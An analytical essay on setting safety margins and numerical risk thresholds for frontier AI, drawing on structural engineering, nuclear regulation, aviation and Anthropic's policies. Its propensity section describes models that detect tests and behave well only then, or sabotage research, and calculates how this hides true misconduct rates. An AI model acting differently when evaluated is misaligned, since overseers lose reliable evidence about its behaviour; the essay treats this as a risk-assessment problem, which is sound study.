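The capacity is also uncertain, because the capability at which a model becomes dangerous depends partly on the rest of the world, whereas a beam's strength is a property of the beam. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model might later need only weaker safeguards if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. It has also changed its thresholds. In 2024 it decided that its original threshold for autonomous replication did not justify stronger safeguards, and made that threshold a checkpoint for further tests. In July 2026 it revised the threshold for automated research, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize". These changes may well have been improvements, but a safety factor gives less assurance if the developer can redefine the capacity as the load approaches it.

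*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes the more basic criticism that capability is only a proxy for risk. Two companies could have identical models, one available to a few vetted laboratories and the other free for anyone to download and modify. Both would get the same score on a capability test, although the second would be far easier to misuse. Poor safeguards can also raise the risk while capability stays the same. The blog commentary reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. A buffer on capability would not have revealed that gap.

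With safeguards and users held constant, a more capable model is probably more dangerous if someone deliberately misuses it. The assumption that risk rises with capability is therefore fairly reasonable for weapons, but less so for accidents, since a less capable model may do damage that a better one would avoid. Even when danger rises with each gain in capability, it can rise very unevenly. If a model can complete nine of the ten steps needed to make a weapon, learning the tenth may matter more than all the others. Anthropic thought in 2024 that capabilities were growing fairly smoothly with scale, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

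There is also no record of outcomes to correct the number against, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the size that Anthropic's policy was meant to prevent (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).

Developers could still calibrate the load. The 2024 policy required informal forecasts of how much a model's test results would improve before the next round of tests. If companies published these forecasts with the later results, they would gradually learn how far the two tend to differ. They could also retest old models with new techniques. If the gain between tests exceeded 8x in only one case in 20, a developer could use 8x as a characteristic value, the kind of figure structural engineers use for floor loads. This would give the allowance for growth a basis in evidence, but it would not show where the threshold belongs.

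### The case for a rough margin

Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer knowing how uncertain their estimates were. They argued that later techniques will probably make a model more capable than it was when tested, so a developer that waits until tests show a dangerous level of capability will act too late. The developer should leave some room even if it doesn't know how large the gain will be. Toxicologists reason similarly when they divide a dose by 10 before they have good data on people. Davidson and colleagues added that a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers used and modified its model, because it could then step in as the danger grew. The developer can't do this once someone has stolen the model or it has released the model for download.

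People can also check whether a company has met a stated number. Anthropic could report in 2024 that some of its tests fell short of the 6x standard because it had written down 6x. A promise to stay "sufficiently" far below a threshold reflects the state of the science more accurately, but it is much harder to tell when a company has broken it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for a "safety margin" but doesn't give a number for it. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, a developer can define measurable tiers based on what its models can do. If it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, it must include a margin. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model will improve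 after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that people will get round the safeguards.

This explains sensibly why a margin is necessary, and it resembles Hansson's list of what safety factors are for in engineering. But the Code has no formula for calculating the margin from these uncertainties, and no default like the toxicologists' factor of 10. Each developer sets its own margin and has to justify its approach to the EU's AI Office. Two developers could therefore set very different margins and both comply, and an outsider would have little basis for deciding which margin was right.

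### Propensity

The discussion so far has concerned what a model can do, but some of the most serious risks also depend on propensity, which is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do. A model might be able to sabotage its developer's research but almost never do so. Anthropic's current policy covers this risk under misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions.

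Propensity has no agreed scale. Testers can count how often a model lies or breaks a rule, but the rate depends on the situations they choose, and one act of sabotage may matter more than a thousand small lies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives its conclusions in words, for example calling severe and pervasive misalignment that the company is unaware of "very unlikely". This may be a fair judgement, but it isn't a number that a developer could divide by a safety factor.

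Even a good scale would not be enough if models behaved differently when they recognised a test. Suppose a developer tolerates a kind of misconduct in 1% of cases and finds it in 0.1% of tests, so the safety factor appears to be 10. If the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, all the misconduct comes from the other 20%, where the rate is 0.5%. The true factor in ordinary use is then 2. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, the same 0.1% test result means a true rate of 10%, which is ten times the limit.

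AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, a source of error for which structural engineers have never needed a safety factor because beams do not respond to being tested. Anthropic warns in version 3.4 of its policy that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing", and it lists among the limitations of the *Risk Report* that models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than it believes. A larger margin is a poor remedy because the error has no obvious upper limit. Developers would do better to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or to monitor what models do in real use.

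### What happens as capabilities grow

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

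If the reviewers are right, Anthropic's models were safe in the way that a floor of unknown strength is safe while the room is nearly empty. The safety margin comes from the small load, which AI companies are working to increase as fast as they can. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports.

In its policy, Anthropic expects that its argument for safety may at first rely heavily on what models can't do. As risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects to draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. As the margin on capability runs out, safety therefore comes to depend on propensity, and nobody knows how to set a margin for that. If a client wants to put heavy machinery on a floor, an engineer checks the floor's strength before the machines arrive. Similarly, Anthropic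 would need convincing evidence about safeguards and propensity before its models become capable enough to require it. The METR review suggests that Anthropic did not yet have that evidence in August 2026.

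## Can AI systems be held to the numerical targets of aviation and nuclear power?

A capability buffer limits risk only indirectly. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also set risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm, and several researchers want AI developers to adopt similar limits. The best-known targets measure very different things, so anyone applying them to AI first needs to know what each one measures.

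### What the targets count

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The limit applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure. Regulators derived it from the accident record, in which serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. They therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour from all such faults together and divided that among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure.

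In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). It set a similar 0.1% goal for fatal cancers among people within 10 miles. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, a page on an educational website, puts the first goal at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. In 1990 the Commission also endorsed a benchmark that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

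A Safety Integrity Level (SIL) applies to a single safety function, such as opening a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. For a function that is rarely needed, the SIL limits the share of demands (times the function is needed) on which it fails. The table includes the ranges from Khlaaf and West (2025), *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*.

| Target | What it counts | Limit |
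|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One kind of catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| US nuclear, prompt death | Death of an average person within a mile | About 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year |
| US nuclear, core damage | Severe damage to a reactor core | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| SIL 1 | Failure of a safety function when needed | 1–10% of demands |
| SIL 2 | The same | 0.1–1% of demands |
| SIL 3 | The same | 0.01–0.1% of demands |
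| SIL 4 | The same | 0.001–0.01% of demands |

The aviation figure is 100,000 times smaller than the one for core damage, mostly because the two use different units. If an aircraft flies 4,000 hours a year and each of the 100 kinds of failure is as likely as the limit allows, its probability of catastrophic failure is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, four times the benchmark for a reactor core. These two annual figures also measure different harms, since a crash may kill everyone on board, while core damage may hurt nobody outside the plant if the containment building holds.

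The SIL ranges in the table measure failures per demand, so how often a system fails also depends on how often it is needed. A pressure relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 500 is in SIL 2. It will fail about once in 5,000 years if the pressure gets too high once every ten years, but about once every 500 days if the pressure gets too high every day. For functions needed more than once a year, IEC 61508, the international standard that defines SILs, instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 then covers rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. A requirement that AI be "as safe as aviation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harm and whether to count it per request, per hour or per year.

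### Starr's margin for uncertainty

Khlaaf and West illustrate an accepted threshold with a proposal by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), Starr suggested that the risk from a plant should never exceed 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the routine risk people accept in daily life. He proposed that designers aim much lower, at 10⁻⁸, which the abstract equates with 0.1 deaths a year per million people.

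These last two figures don't agree, because 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷, not 10⁻⁸. The error is in Starr's own abstract, and it recurs in Khlaaf and West and in the NRC's history. Starr probably meant 10⁻⁸ (0.01 per million), because that is the figure in Solomon and Nelson's *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1982), a survey of about 90 proposed criteria for the research organisation RAND.

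Starr deliberately left the gap between the target and the upper bound because engineers can only estimate a plant's risk. A plant designed for a risk far below the limit should stay within it even if the estimate is badly wrong. The gap is in effect a safety factor on risk, equal to 10,000 if the target is 10⁻⁸. Solomon and Nelson worried that such a large factor might cancel the benefit of having a number. The Commission's advisory committee had proposed a goal and an upper limit for early deaths that were only a factor of 5 apart, and Solomon and Nelson had no rationale for preferring one approach to the other.

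Solomon and Nelson's survey also shows that whether a reactor meets a numerical target can depend on how the regulator treats uncertainty. The main US study of reactor safety, published in 1975, gave a best estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, which is below the later benchmark of 10⁻⁴. Its upper estimate, at the 95% confidence level, was 4 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the benchmark. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to use mean estimates. Solomon and Nelson found that none of the criteria dealt adequately with uncertain data, and that criteria could differ by orders of magnitude and still have equally plausible justifications.

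### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

Khlaaf and West write about military uses of AI, but their main argument applies to any use where failures can kill. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. In Khlaaf and West's view, AI companies have taken over both setting the limit and showing that their systems stay within it.

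Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, describes a robustness target based on a safety case. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. If a company derives the target from its own safety case, the target does not provide an independent check.

Khlaaf and West also object that companies have replaced risk thresholds with claims about capabilities and behaviour, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". They complain that such claims come with no probability and no clear definition of a catastrophe. They are right about the probability, but a little unfair to Anthropic about the definition, because its 2023 policy gave rough figures for deaths and damage.

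Khlaaf had earlier argued that AI failures are systematic and that methods designed for hardware that wears out don't fit them. Khlaaf and West still want developers to meet hardware's established numerical thresholds, and say that foundation models are "no exception". They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They offer no figure for thresholds specific to AI, and call for bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to agree on one.

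A numerical threshold can keep an AI system out of a dangerous job even when nobody can measure the system's failure rate. For example, if a developer can't show that a model meets the threshold for choosing military targets, the armed forces shouldn't use it for that purpose. A threshold is less helpful for a general chatbot that millions of people already use, where the regulator has to decide what to do about a risk of unknown size.

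The history of nuclear regulation is also more complicated than Khlaaf and West's account suggests. Engineers on the Commission's advisory committee drafted the first trial goals in 1980, and industry bodies offered their own. Starr thought technologists should leave such decisions to society, but he proposed his figures while working for the electricity industry's research institute. The Commission then held workshops that included public interest groups, invited public comments and made the final choice among the proposals. AI regulators could likewise ask experts to propose numbers and make the final choice themselves.

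The Commission did not make the goals a condition for licensing plants. It concluded in 1990 that the uncertainties were still too large for that. Plants had to comply with ordinary regulations, and the Commission used the goals to judge whether those regulations were strict enough. A rule that companies must demonstrate a catastrophe rate below 10⁻⁴ per year before releasing an AI model would therefore require more of AI developers than the United States required of reactor operators, who understood much better how their systems could fail.

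One of Khlaaf and West's supporting claims, that the neural networks behind current models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, is out of date. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that were open for decades, and no training data contained those proofs. Khlaaf and West infer from their claim that such models may fail in the confusion of war. That worry remains, because the proofs show that AI systems can solve unfamiliar problems but not that they do so reliably. A system can fail at a problem 999 times and still count as successful if a proof checker accepts its thousandth attempt, but a system that selects targets has no such checker.

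### Proposed risk thresholds for AI

The most specific proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) looks at how other industries limit accidents that kill 1,000 or more people. The highest rates that regulators tolerate range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ such accidents per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the 10⁻⁴ limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The 10⁻¹⁰ limit comes from Czech rules for hazardous facilities and may be unrealistically strict.

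They tentatively suggest that AI companies choose a figure in this range as the threshold for their fourth safety level and set the threshold for the third level 100 times lower. For example, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ for the fourth level would mean 10⁻⁶ for the third. The UK's nuclear regulator uses the same ratio, calling a 10⁻⁴ risk of death per year unacceptable and a 10⁻⁶ risk broadly acceptable. The limits should fall in proportion to the number of deaths, so 10⁻⁴ for a disaster that kills 1,000 people would become 10⁻⁷ for one that kills a million.

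The proposal would have been a large change. At the time, Anthropic was considering a fourth level that began when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was already above 1% per year without AI. On that estimate, Anthropic's threshold would have allowed AI to add a risk 100 times the most lenient limit in the survey. The threshold would also have risen whenever the risk from other sources rose.

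However, the range covers a factor of a million, so choosing a figure within it matters far more than deciding to use the range. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. If ten companies each have a model with a risk of 10⁻⁴, the total risk is about 10⁻³. The thresholds apply to the risk before safeguards, so a company would use them to decide when to add protection, whereas an industrial limit usually applies to a plant with its protection in place.

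Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about using such numbers directly. They consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model, and that companies might be tempted to produce low ones. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the tolerable level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, likewise advises companies to aim for good rather than perfect thresholds while data are scarce.

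A company needs a quantitative risk model to work out what level of capability corresponds to a tolerable risk. Murray and colleagues tested one part of such a model in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study in which experts used AI models' results on a set of hacking tasks to estimate probabilities of harm. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues adapted methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors using their approach trace the routes to harm, place each in a band of likelihood and severity, and record their assumptions.

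A simplified example shows how wide the results can be. Suppose a regulator tolerates 10⁻⁴ AI-assisted attacks per year that kill 1,000 people, and analysts make three estimates:

- Between 0.1 and 10 groups a year would attempt such an attack.
- The model would give a group the decisive help it needed in 1–30% of cases.
- An attack with that help would kill 1,000 people in 0.1–10% of cases.

Multiplying the middle values (1, 5.5% and 1%) gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴ attacks per year, five times the limit. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range runs from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 46 per year. That range includes the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the analysts can't tell whether the model meets it.

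The capability threshold is just as uncertain. With the middle values for the other two estimates, the model stays within the limit if it gives decisive help to no more than 1% of groups. With the highest values, the figure falls to 0.01%. With the lowest, the model could help every group and still comply. The calculation can still show which estimate most needs improving, but the resulting threshold is largely a judgement.

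### How much testing a target requires

Testing could in principle replace some of these judgements. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/p trials, so testers need about that many without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ per demand, the upper end of SIL 4, requires about 30,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

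AI companies can accumulate usage data faster than aircraft makers can. A chatbot that handles a billion requests a day reaches 3 billion in three days. If the harm is common and easy to recognise, such as a wrong answer to a routine question about medicine doses, a company can check a random sample and measure even a fairly low rate with confidence.

Even billions of requests give a company little evidence about its model's risk of contributing to a catastrophe, because nearly all of them are irrelevant to that risk. Suppose one request in 100 million comes from someone who could build a weapon with the model's help. Only 30 requests in 3 billion would then be relevant. Even if the model refused all 30, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about 10% of such requests.

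The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A company that replaces its model every few months has to start counting again, unless it can show that the new model fails in the same ways as the old one. An aircraft type, by contrast, may fly for decades with few changes to its critical systems.

Hostile users break the assumption that future requests will resemble past ones. They search for requests that make the model fail, and once one user finds such a request, thousands of others can copy it. A model could go from no failures in a billion requests to failing daily without having changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced a similar difficulty in 1983 and left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had "no basis for measuring risk" of that kind. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, so a target that left it out would be much less useful.

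### How aviation certifies software

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of testing long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method could confirm the very low failure rates that aircraft need from software. Running several separately written programs side by side does not solve the problem, because confirming that they fail independently would take just as much testing.

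Aviation regulators apply the target of 10⁻⁹ to an aircraft's systems, but they do not require a failure rate for software. Engineers calculate how often the hardware will fail. For software, the standard DO-178C sets a level of rigour that depends on how bad a failure would be. At the highest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code and all the code back to a requirement. They must also test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that changing either the altitude or the wheel position alone can change whether the warning sounds.

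Nobody can convert this work into a probability of 10⁻⁹, but regulators accept it as a source of initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this confidence lets a record of safe flights count for much more. A trained model has no lines of code that correspond to requirements such as "do not help anyone make a weapon", so AI developers can't simply copy the approach. They have neither the failure rate nor the evidence that aviation regulators accept in its place.

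AI systems with narrow functions can meet less demanding targets. To show that a camera system stops a machine in at least 99 of every 100 cases where a worker's hand gets too close, a factory needs about 300 trials without a failure, provided that the trials resemble real conditions. If hands rarely get that close, this would put the system at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the factory needs a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it can add a mechanical guard that also fails in 1 case in 100. Together they meet the target if they fail independently, which is easier to argue for a camera and a mechanical guard than for two AI models trained on similar data.
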